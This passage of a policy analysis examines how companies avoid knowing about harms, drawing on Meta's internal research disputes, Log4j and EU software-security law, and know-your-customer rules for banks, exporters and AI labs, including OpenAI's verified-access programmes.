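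Meta's critics often cite Project Mercury, a study that Meta stopped in 2020. Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. A court filing by American school districts, described by Insurance Journal (2025), alleges that Meta then ended the work without publishing it, although a Meta researcher insisted the study showed a causal effect on how much people compared themselves with others.

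Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the method was flawed. In a fuller reply quoted by Legal Reader, he said the study was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that they had failed. People who expect to feel better without Facebook may report feeling better for that reason alone. This is a real weakness in such studies, since participants know they have given up Facebook. But Meta could have tried a better design, and the filing alleges that it called off further work.

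Project Mercury ended before any leak, so it can't show how publicity affected Meta's research. The evidence on that begins in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported Meta's finding that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, leaked the documents behind the report.

The next day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed senior colleagues about whether to change how the company researched social issues. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes the email, which became public through a New Mexico lawsuit. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," Zuckerberg wrote, and he said this had worked "surprisingly well" for Apple. He thought YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand", and that Meta attracted criticism by reporting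 more child abuse material than others did.

This is unusually direct evidence of the incentive, from the person best placed to act on it. The cost he describes is easy to add to the testing condition. If a bad result has a chance *q* of leaking, and a leak costs the company *L*, the company tests when

*c* < *p*(*sH* − *F* − *qL*) + *b*

Two executives replied with reasons to continue. Javier Olivan called the research "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to problems clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. David Ginsberg argued that it helped Meta build a good product, which is the *b* in the condition. Guy Rosen, who led work on platform safety, then listed options, from centralising the sensitive research teams to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives recommended centralising them, partly to control who could see the results. Meta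 says it has continued to study sensitive subjects, including teenagers' well-being.

### Was the research cut after the leak?

Former employees describe much tighter control. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers began to review plans, data and reports at every stage. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he alleged that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that the company could claim not to know about them. In his survey of people who used Meta's virtual-reality headsets, 44% reported some harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it had decided the answers were too "risky" for it to know.

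If that account is accurate, this was a plain case of strategic ignorance. WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms* reports that a second researcher, Cayce Savage, testified that Meta had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" built on selected examples, according to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025).

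Savage also accused Meta of deliberately ignoring the presence of young children in virtual reality. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent before a service collects personal data from a child under 13, but it covers a general-audience service only if the company actually knows it is dealing with such a child. In June 2026 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found that, if the law applied, Meta had not met its requirements on notice and consent. What Meta knew about its youngest users remained in dispute, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Not knowing their ages could therefore have been a valuable defence.

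The best documentary evidence about the lawyers' role comes from four sets of messages between Meta researchers, sent between November 2022 and July 2023, after the lawsuits had begun. Judge Yvonne Williams describes them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two sets, researchers pass on advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. In another, they describe lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of litigation risk.

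Conversations with lawyers are normally confidential, but Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not withhold these messages, because there was probable cause to believe the advice furthered misconduct. She did not decide whether misconduct had occurred. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

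Two California courts examined the same messages in January 2026 and kept them confidential. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court found that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. The state court held that advice about "the direction of a client's future research activities" is confidential as long as the client does not destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. In July the D.C. appeals court declined to overturn Williams because it saw no clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

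The California rulings fit the usual purpose of confidentiality, which is to let companies speak frankly with their lawyers. But they leave a gap when a company drops a research question on legal advice, because there is no answer for a court to examine and the advice itself may stay secret. When a company edits a finished study instead, a court can compare the edited version with the earlier one.

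The evidence suggests that Meta restricted and redirected its research after 2021 but did not stop it. Sattizahn ran his headset surveys after the leak, and Meta points to its continuing work. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, written by critics of social media companies, describes a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that leaks and lawsuits have made public. It can't show how many studies Meta chose not to run, and there is no public count of Meta's research before and after the leak.

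The main causes also seem to have been bad publicity and lawsuits. Zuckerberg's email was about criticism, and the lawyers' advice was about investigators and plaintiffs. Even if Congress repealed every statutory duty or liability that depends on what a company knows, companies would still have reason to worry about what their own files contain.

### Did it pay not to look?

By August 2026, Meta had lost two cases in state courts. A Los Angeles jury blamed Meta and Google for a young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, and Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million after a jury found that it had failed to protect young users from sexual exploitation.

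The four states' trial opened in Oakland that month. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified about an internal survey of more than 200,000 users in which younger people reported more harmful experiences on almost every issue. Meta had instead published estimates of how often content broke its rules, which Béjar said gave a false impression of safety. Meta's lawyer replied that the states had taken its studies out of context and that the company had tried to reduce the risks it found.

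Meta settled with nearly all the states about a week later. JURIST puts the agreements at roughly $18 billion, with no admission of wrongdoing. In October, Meta also settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). None of these results established whether Meta had cut research to avoid knowing.

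The lawsuits offer only mixed support for Zuckerberg's view that other companies did better by studying less. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were less detailed than those against Meta, as one would expect if those companies had fewer studies to hand over. But the Los Angeles jury held Google responsible as well, so whatever YouTube had avoided learning did not protect it. Meta's research also made its reassuring public statements legally riskier, because it is easier to show that a company lied about a harm if it had studied that harm.

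Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff, but not to legally privileged material. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* reports that Meta also agreed to set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. Researchers there could study questions that Meta's lawyers would prefer to avoid, though users who consent may differ from those who don't.

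### Which rule would suit a lab?

A lab with its own chatbot stores users' conversations, much as a platform stores posts, but the lab's model writes the replies, so it is doubtful that section 230 applies. The section protects a service only from liability for information that "another" person or company provided, and it does not protect a company that helps create or develop that information. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said that it does not cover what generative AI produces.

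The case for protection is that a model responds to a user's prompt and draws on text other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a web page. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot repeats a user's words or quotes a source, but much weaker when the model writes new advice or a new justification for rejecting a job applicant, since no one else wrote that text. Labs have also argued that the US Constitution protects a model's output as speech. The Florida court in Megan Garcia's lawsuit declined to accept this at an early stage.

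Even if section 230 did apply to AI labs, it would be a poor fit. Its immunity makes most sense for a company that carries other people's words and can't check them all. A lab can test its own model and change how it behaves, and immunity would remove a reason to do so.

The Digital Services Act is a better starting point, because it protects voluntary searches and makes the largest companies investigate general risks. A rule like Article 34 would require a lab to study each year how its own chatbot affects users, whether or not anyone has complained. Meta's history suggests that the lab should not choose all the research questions. The Act leaves platforms much freedom in how they measure risk, so access for auditors and outside researchers matters as much as the duty to investigate.

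A similar duty could apply to the models a lab supplies to others, together with the specific-knowledge rule from *Viacom*. The lab would have to estimate how much of its traffic involves hiring and test for the harms that follow, but publishing the estimate would not by itself make the lab responsible for a particular toolmaker. The lab would still have a reason not to identify the toolmaker, and this approach would miss any customer that does not use the lab's own API.

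## What did software supply-chain rules do to what vendors checked?

Most commercial software contains parts that its vendor did not write, just as the hiring tool contains a model that the toolmaker did not train. Many of these parts are open source, meaning anyone may read, use and change the code, usually for free. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability, and vendors that sell finished programs try to limit theirs too. A flaw in one part can therefore reach thousands of products while the companies best placed to find it pay for little of the harm. Because *s* in the testing condition is low all along the chain, vendors had little reason to check their parts even before any law tied duties to what they knew.

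### The vendors that had to search their own products

Log4j is a free component that keeps a record of what a program does, such as each attempt to log in. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere while it wrote a record. As a result, an attacker could type a specially written line of text into a login box, and Log4j might fetch and run code from the attacker's computer.

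More than eight years later, on 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, now known as Log4Shell, to Apache. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, reports that a Chinese security firm posted about the flaw on 9 December, a day before Apache released a fix. It also reports that the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second within five days of the disclosure.

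Anyone could download Log4j without telling Apache, so nobody had a list of its users to warn. Vendors had to search their own products for it, as did their customers. ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j* reports that Cisco described such a search to Congress. One US government department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks.

The search was hard because many products contained Log4j only indirectly. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* reports that more than 35,000 packages were affected, over 8% of the main public collection of Java components. Google engineers who examined these packages in December 2021 found that only about 7,000 used Log4j directly. The rest relied on it through other components, often several steps removed, so a vendor could read all its own code without seeing the name Log4j.

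This ignorance was probably not strategic. No rule penalised vendors for knowing what their products contained, but few customers paid for that knowledge either. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that coped best already understood where they used Log4j. It also found fewer successful attacks than many experts had predicted, so some vendors that had kept no records may have suffered little harm as a result.

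### Why some vendors resisted a list of parts

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. A vendor that has one can compare it with public databases of known flaws and quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its products. President Biden had promoted these lists in an executive order seven months before Log4Shell. The Board recommended better tools for making them and asked the government to explore a transparency requirement for its suppliers.

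A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2022 would have gone further by requiring suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security to provide a list of parts and either certify that those parts had no known vulnerabilities or disclose the vulnerabilities and plan how to deal with them. Trade groups including BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council asked Congress to remove the provision, and the final law left it out.

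Vendors objected that the tools were immature and that a list of components would raise false alarms. The second objection is a good one, because a product may contain a flawed component but never run the flawed part, and a customer can't tell this from the list. Some vendors also feared that the lists would help attackers. The lists might help them a little, but attackers tried Log4Shell hundreds of times a second without first learning who used Log4j.

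A list of software components also creates evidence that could be used against the vendor. Customers can use it to work out how long the vendor left a published flaw in place, and a vendor that compiled the list can hardly claim it didn't know what it shipped. This gives vendors a reason to resist providing lists, which they are unlikely to admit, although the practical objections alone could explain their resistance.

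### Signing a statement that you check

Under a 2022 policy, US government agencies also had to obtain a signed form from their software vendors describing how the vendors worked. The chief executive or a designated employee attested, among other things, that the company built its software in secure environments, used automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities, and had a way for outsiders to report them. Because the form covered whether a vendor checked for flaws, not whether it knew of any, a vendor that had never looked could not honestly sign it.

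A false signature could be expensive under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. This is broader than the *Global-Tech* test for wilful blindness, which recklessness does not meet. Whistleblowers can bring cases themselves and keep part of the money, so a company also has to consider what its own engineers know.

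Two settlements show how this works for software security. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million over video surveillance software sold to public bodies. A contractor had told the company about the software's flaws in 2008, years before Cisco dealt with them. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold them to agencies without an adequate security programme and had misrepresented their compliance with security standards. The government maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Neither case concerned the attestation form, and no public case appears to have depended on it.

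The False Claims Act therefore gives a vendor little to gain from not checking once it has said that it checks. But a vendor that has promised nothing about security has said much less that could be false, so the form mattered because it got that promise from every vendor.

The Trump administration has since made the form optional. It first withdrew a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, which many in the industry took as a sign of disfavour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled the requirement. The office argued that the requirement had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). The memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), makes each agency's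 head responsible for the security of what the agency runs.

Agencies may still use the form, and must keep complete inventories of their software and hardware, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). They can also decide whether to ask for bills of materials. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects the new approach to create more uncertainty for vendors than the standard process the government introduced in 2024.

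The budget office's argument has some merit, since the same form covered a scheduling program and the software that runs a hospital. But now, unless an agency asks, a vendor doesn't have to say that it checks. The standard process lasted less than two years, and there seems to be no public measure of whether it made vendors check more.

### What counts as knowing under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has moved in the opposite direction with its *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers most software and connected devices sold there. The act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. Only some of its duties depend on what a manufacturer knows.

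| Duty | What triggers it | Does a manufacturer gain by not looking? |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities | Knowledge, including knowledge of public listings | Not for listed flaws |
| Assess risks, check components and test regularly | Selling the product | No |
| Tell whoever maintains a component about a flaw in it | Identifying the flaw | Possibly |
| Correct or withdraw a product that breaks the rules | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it does | Not if the signs are clear |
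| Report attacks on the product | Becoming aware of them | Possibly, until someone else reports them |

The Commission reads "known" broadly in the first duty, which appears to depend on what a manufacturer actually knows. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) says that a manufacturer should be regarded as knowing about an exploitable vulnerability that appears in a major public database. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by not consulting the database. It still has time to investigate, because a published flaw may not affect its product.

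A manufacturer can also know about a flaw from its own tests, which on its own would discourage testing. The Act counters this by making tests compulsory. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that under the final guidance, adopted in July, a manufacturer must review its tests as new threats appear, rather than just repeat them, for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. It must also judge risks by the law's standard of adequate security, not by its own budget or appetite for risk.

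The Act's requirement to list components is weaker. Manufacturers must draw up a bill of materials, but it only has to cover "top-level" components, the ones a product uses directly. A list that stopped there would have missed Log4j in most of the packages that Log4Shell affected. Manufacturers do not have to publish the list, though regulators can ask for it.

### When the reporting clock starts

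A manufacturer that becomes aware of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available or, for severe security incidents, within a month after the 72-hour notice. A manufacturer that misses these deadlines can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

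According to Jones Day (2026), a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes the boundary as "knowledge rather than existence". A manufacturer need not search its old products for attacks or report a serious flaw that nobody is exploiting. A company that finds a flaw in its own tests therefore has to address it but usually doesn't have to report it, which limits the legal burden of testing.

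As with the deadlines for reporting AI incidents, a company with poor monitoring will owe its report later. But it can't control every way it might learn of a problem. Under the draft guidance, it must immediately assess a tip from a customer, a journalist or anyone else. The Act also requires it to maintain a contact point for people reporting flaws, which can't consist only of automated tools. A company that wanted to stay ignorant would have to break these other rules to avoid receiving such reports.

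A manufacturer could still delay deciding that it was certain a flaw was being exploited. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu noted in September 2026 that the reporting form did not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw. Regulators would have to rely on the company's own records, which gives a company that wants to delay a reason to keep poor ones.

It is too early to say whether the Act has changed what companies check. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Greenbone, cites a survey by the Open Source Security Foundation and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State told The IT Nerd (*In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates*, 2026) that many companies still lacked accurate lists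 of the software in their products. Greenbone and Finite State both sell products to manufacturers with these problems, so they have an interest in making the problems look serious.

### Who answers for free code?

Log4j's maintainers knew its code better than any vendor did, so they could probably have tested it with the least effort. But they were volunteers who earned nothing from the products built on it. Full legal duties might have driven them to stop publishing their work.

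The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of the burden on companies that sell products. A manufacturer that uses a free component must take care that the component doesn't make the product insecure, but it doesn't have to make the component itself comply with the Act. Stewards, the Act's term for organisations that support open-source projects over the long term, have lighter duties and face no fines. They must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), they must report attacks only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

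Thousands of manufacturers may depend on the same component, so each has a reason to leave the checking to the others. The Act partly addresses this by requiring a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to tell its maintainer and share any fix it has written. One company's check can then protect all the others. The European Commission's draft guidance limits this duty to flaws in the component itself. The duty does not cover flaws that appear only when a manufacturer combines the component with other code, although the Commission encourages companies to report unexpected behaviour.

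The AI Act's rules on supplier contracts contain no clear equivalent of this duty. Under a similar duty, a toolmaker that discovered the model it used was marking down people with ethnic-minority names would have to tell the lab. The duty would begin only once the toolmaker identified the problem, so the toolmaker would also need a duty to test.

### Paying strangers to find flaws

Vendors learn about many flaws in their software from people outside the company. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an outside researcher reports a flaw to the vendor privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing. For many years, researchers who did this risked a lawsuit or prosecution, because testing someone else's system can break computer-crime law. Vendors could reduce that risk by publishing a policy that permitted testing within set limits. Some also began to pay for useful reports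 through bug bounty programmes.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined programmes that paid outsiders to report security flaws in two web browsers. Over about three years, Google paid roughly $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, and Mozilla paid roughly $570,000 for 190 on Firefox. The programmes accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The researchers concluded that paying outsiders compared favourably with hiring more full-time staff. Some of these flaws would have been found anyway. Both companies also already took security seriously, so the figures may not apply to vendors that don't.

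The US Department of Defense tried the same approach in 2016. More than 1,400 people registered to test some of its public websites, and in under a month they found 138 valid flaws. The pilot cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the participants.

Bounties lower *c* in the testing condition, because the vendor pays outsiders only for flaws they find. Permitting outsiders to test also reduces what a vendor gains from strategic ignorance, since they will look for flaws even if the vendor doesn't.

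A company can also misuse a bounty to keep a discovery quiet. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. While the FTC was investigating Uber's security, the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. Uber already knew about the theft, and a rule that only requires companies to look for security problems cannot stop them from hiding what they find.

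Governments can also discourage researchers from reporting flaws. Press reports suggested that China had punished Alibaba because its engineer told Apache about Log4Shell before the company told the government. Chinese officials told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba had notified the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after the engineer emailed Apache, but they did not answer the Board's question about a penalty. The Board worried that such a punishment would deter others from reporting flaws to the people who could fix them.

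### A model is harder to list and to patch

A lab that sells its model through an API has a large advantage over Apache because it has a list of customers. It can warn them all and change the model for everyone at once. A lab that publishes its weights is more like Apache, since its model may be inside products under another name. A bill of materials that recorded the model and its version would help there, and also show a retailer when its hiring tool had switched to a different model.

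But the list would give only the model's name. A vendor can replace a faulty software component, while a model's tendency to give lower scores to people with certain names comes from training and isn't a separate part that the vendor could list or remove. The Commission's reading of "known" also depends on an established public database, and there is none for defects like this with the authority of those for software. A regulator could try to build one, but each entry would have to specify the model version, the task, the wording of the prompt and how often the failure occurred.

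Repairs to models are also less certain than software patches. Apache needed four releases in December 2021 to deal with Log4Shell and the related flaws that researchers then found, but a vendor could check the version number to confirm that it had installed the latest one. If a lab retrains its model to treat names equally, the version number shows only that the model has changed. Someone has to rerun the CV test and check whether the retraining has altered other rankings. A duty to test models would therefore have to apply after each significant update, much as the Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers keep testing after the sale.

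The Act will apply directly to few labs' APIs, because it generally excludes software that a company runs remotely for its customers. It could still affect what those customers ask the labs. Under the draft guidance, for example, the manufacturer of an e-reader that relies on another company's online storage should treat that service like a component. A toolmaker that sold its hiring tool as a program for retailers to install might likewise have to examine a lab's API, though only for security.

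Software vendors also can't easily stay ignorant of flaws for long, because attackers look for them whether or not the vendor does, and the victims often notice. By contrast, nobody profits from discovering that a hiring tool is unfair to some applicants, and outside researchers can't easily test a tool that only employers can use. If neither the lab nor the toolmaker runs the CV test, the unfairness could last as long as the product.

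## Can know-your-customer rules make labs find out who uses their models?

A lab that wants to know which customers use its models to rank job applicants has to ask them, and neither the AI Act nor Colorado's law requires it to do so. Banks likewise have little reason to ask about their customers, since a deposit is worth the same to them whoever made it. Governments therefore imposed know-your-customer rules, which require a company to establish who its customer is and, in stricter versions, what the customer intends to do.

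### What a bank has to ask

In the US these duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and tightened after the attacks of September 2001. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out the banking rules before proposing a version for AI. For a new business account, the process has four steps:

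1. The bank establishes who the customer is, and who owns or controls the company behind the account.
2. It learns what the account is for, judges how risky the customer is, and investigates the riskier ones further.
3. It watches for payments that don't fit what it has learned.
4. It reports suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

Suppose a café tells its bank to expect takings of about $5,000 a week, and $400,000 then arrives from an engineering firm abroad. The bank notices because it knows what a café's account should look like. If it had only checked the owner's passport, it would have had no reason to find the payment unusual.

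A rule like this adds a term to the testing condition, the penalty *k* that a company can expect for not having looked. The company then looks when *c* is less than *p*(*sH* − *F*) + *b* + *k*. Unlike *p*(*sH* − *F*), *k* does not depend on how likely the problem is or who pays for the harm. In the invented example, a lab liable only for defects it knew about would have tested once *k* exceeded 5.

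However, regulators have to enforce the penalty. Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp increase in reports, though some customers became more evasive.

The system is expensive. Egan and Heim cite a LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. LexisNexis sells compliance tools, so it has an interest in a high figure, and the estimate covers much more than identity checks. But the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network's 2024 budget was $229 million, so banks probably spend over a hundred times as much as the agency that receives their reports.

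The amount of crime this uncovers is harder to estimate. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their suspicious activity reports. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that sent it, so the share they use is probably higher. Still, banks have an incentive to send too many reports, because they can be penalized for failing to send one but risk very little by sending a useless one.

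Banks can also avoid the checks by turning customers away. GAO estimated in 2018 that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering. Checking a money-transfer shop can cost a bank more than it earns from the account. A bank that refuses all such shops complies with the law without learning anything about them.

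### "Do not self-blind"

American export controls deal with strategic ignorance more directly. Many depend on what a seller knows about who will use a product and for what, so a seller might hope to escape them by not finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, addresses this in its know-your-customer guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*.

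An exporter must first look for "red flags", circumstances that suggest the buyer plans something improper. One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. If the exporter finds no red flags, it can normally believe the customer and doesn't have to investigate. If it finds any, it has to ask about the final user, use and destination. An exporter that gets no satisfactory explanation and ships anyway risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation. Instead of shipping, it can drop the sale, or send BIS what it has found and wait.

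Under the heading "Do not self-blind" in the guidance, BIS tells exporters not to avoid red flags by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. For example, a company should not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the product is for. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability and usually counts against it in enforcement. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the knowledge of the whole company. A company may be blinding itself too if its salespeople have no way to report suspicions to senior staff.

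An identity check would not fix that sales policy. The company could verify every buyer's passport while its staff steered each conversation away from the one subject that mattered. Under BIS's guidance, steering the conversation that way itself puts the company at risk. A lab under the same rule would be in trouble if it told its salespeople not to ask recruitment firms what they were building, or dropped a question from its sign-up form because the answers had become awkward.

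The legal definition behind the guidance is also broad. BIS defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, and infers this awareness from a person's conscious disregard or "willful avoidance" of facts. An exporter who thinks its chips are very probably going to a forbidden buyer can therefore count as knowing without having avoided anything, whereas the *Global-Tech* test also requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. NYU's blog on compliance and enforcement traces the BIS standard to 1996 in export rules, and to 1988 in the US law against bribing foreign officials.

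The guidance tells firms not to cut off information "that comes to your firm", but a lab that sells access through a web page and a credit card form may never receive any about how customers use its models. Without a red flag, the lab would also have no duty to ask, so the rule works best in businesses where buyers and sellers talk. The guidance also states that it does not change or interpret the regulations. BIS (2004) proposed to delete that sentence and to create a safe harbour for exporters that was linked to the red flags, but the sentence is still there.

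Export controls have not usually applied to a lab's API either. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS historically did not count foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export if they could not download it and received no controlled technology. A lawmaker who wanted labs to follow the self-blinding rule would have to write it into AI law.

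### From banks to data centres

Egan and Heim wanted to apply banking's know-your-customer rules to the companies that rent out computing power, one step above the labs in the supply chain. Their scheme would cover customers using about as much computation as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. The cloud company would verify the customer's identity and ownership, ask in broad terms what the computing was for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. One such profile might be a customer that asks for far more computing power than today's best models need.

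The scheme has a great advantage because cloud companies already hold the main information they would need. They bill by the hour for each chip, so they can work out how many operations a customer has used without opening the customer's files. But Egan and Heim concede that cloud companies can ask customers what they intend to do and may still struggle to verify the answers, partly because some services make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking at how the customer wants its chips connected, which tends to differ between training a model and running one.

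The scheme would identify companies that build powerful models. Egan and Heim did not design it to find out how people use a finished model, and they don't address that question. A hiring tool, for example, would need far too little computing power to reach the threshold.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule with some of the same elements for American cloud companies. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those that trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finishing the rule. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity checks were based on an earlier order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not rule them out.

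BIS had meanwhile added a red flag for cloud companies. If a customer from most foreign countries was training a certain category of model, the cloud company should ask whether the customer planned to export it. In November 2026 BIS abolished that category, along with most of the January 2025 rule that created it.

The same November 2026 rule introduced a different control on remote use. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls, as Wiley explains, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent time on one in a third country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to prevent customers from using such arrangements to get around the controls on shipping chips.

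The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

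The rule also covers later changes in whom a data centre serves. A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers may need a licence before it starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to obtain one. Data centres therefore have to keep checking their customers, as banks do.

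This rule depends on what a company knows, but it defines knowledge so broadly that companies gain much less by not asking. A chip seller that strongly suspects where the computing power will go cannot rely on having no proof. It still only needs to find out who owns the customers and how much computing power they use. A Chinese retailer screening applicants counts the same as a Chinese lab training a model. The rule is only weeks old, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so there is no record yet of what data centres have learned from it.

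### What OpenAI asks before it relaxes a safeguard

Labs have begun to run their own checks on users where a model's abilities are most dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI is moving from restricting what its models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests about computer security, and planned to extend vetted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

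The programme is now called Daybreak. Individual applicants need a paid plan and a government document for the identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, which makes it more likely that the person using the account is the one it checked. It rejects applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Organisations go through a "Know Your Business" check by the outside company Persona before OpenAI decides whether they are suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

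OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the people affected, and told them to apply again. It has not said how many people this involved or whether any of them should have been refused.

OpenAI's biology programme requires customers to disclose more about use. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation has to describe its research, and the purpose must fit its institutional mission. It may then use the programme only for the kinds of work in its approved application, and has to tell OpenAI if its answers change. It must also report any misuse or suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. These terms include most of what banks do under know-your-customer rules, except that the customer has to report on itself.

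OpenAI benefits from asking, because a false answer on the form is a breach of contract and the customer must cover OpenAI's losses if someone sues over a use that broke the terms. The form protects OpenAI whether or not the answer is honest, at least if the customer can afford to pay, whereas Colorado's exemption for components makes a lab worse off if a customer answers honestly.

These programmes are limited evidence against the idea that labs always prefer not to know. OpenAI asks the questions of customers who want a safeguard loosened. A company that wants to rank job applicants can use an ordinary model, so it has no reason to apply to such a programme.

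Other checks concern who a customer is, not its purpose. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse to serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not sell, such as China, wherever the customer was based. To enforce a ban like that, a lab has to know who owns the customer and who owns the owner, which a passport check can't establish. Public records may not help much. American companies were to start reporting their owners to the Treasury in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies.

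### The hiring tool passes the identity check

The company that makes the hiring tool could easily meet these requirements, since it is a registered business with a bank account and nothing to hide. The lab may know its name, address, owners and credit card number without knowing that it ranks people for shop jobs. The table shows what different rules would add to the lab's knowledge.

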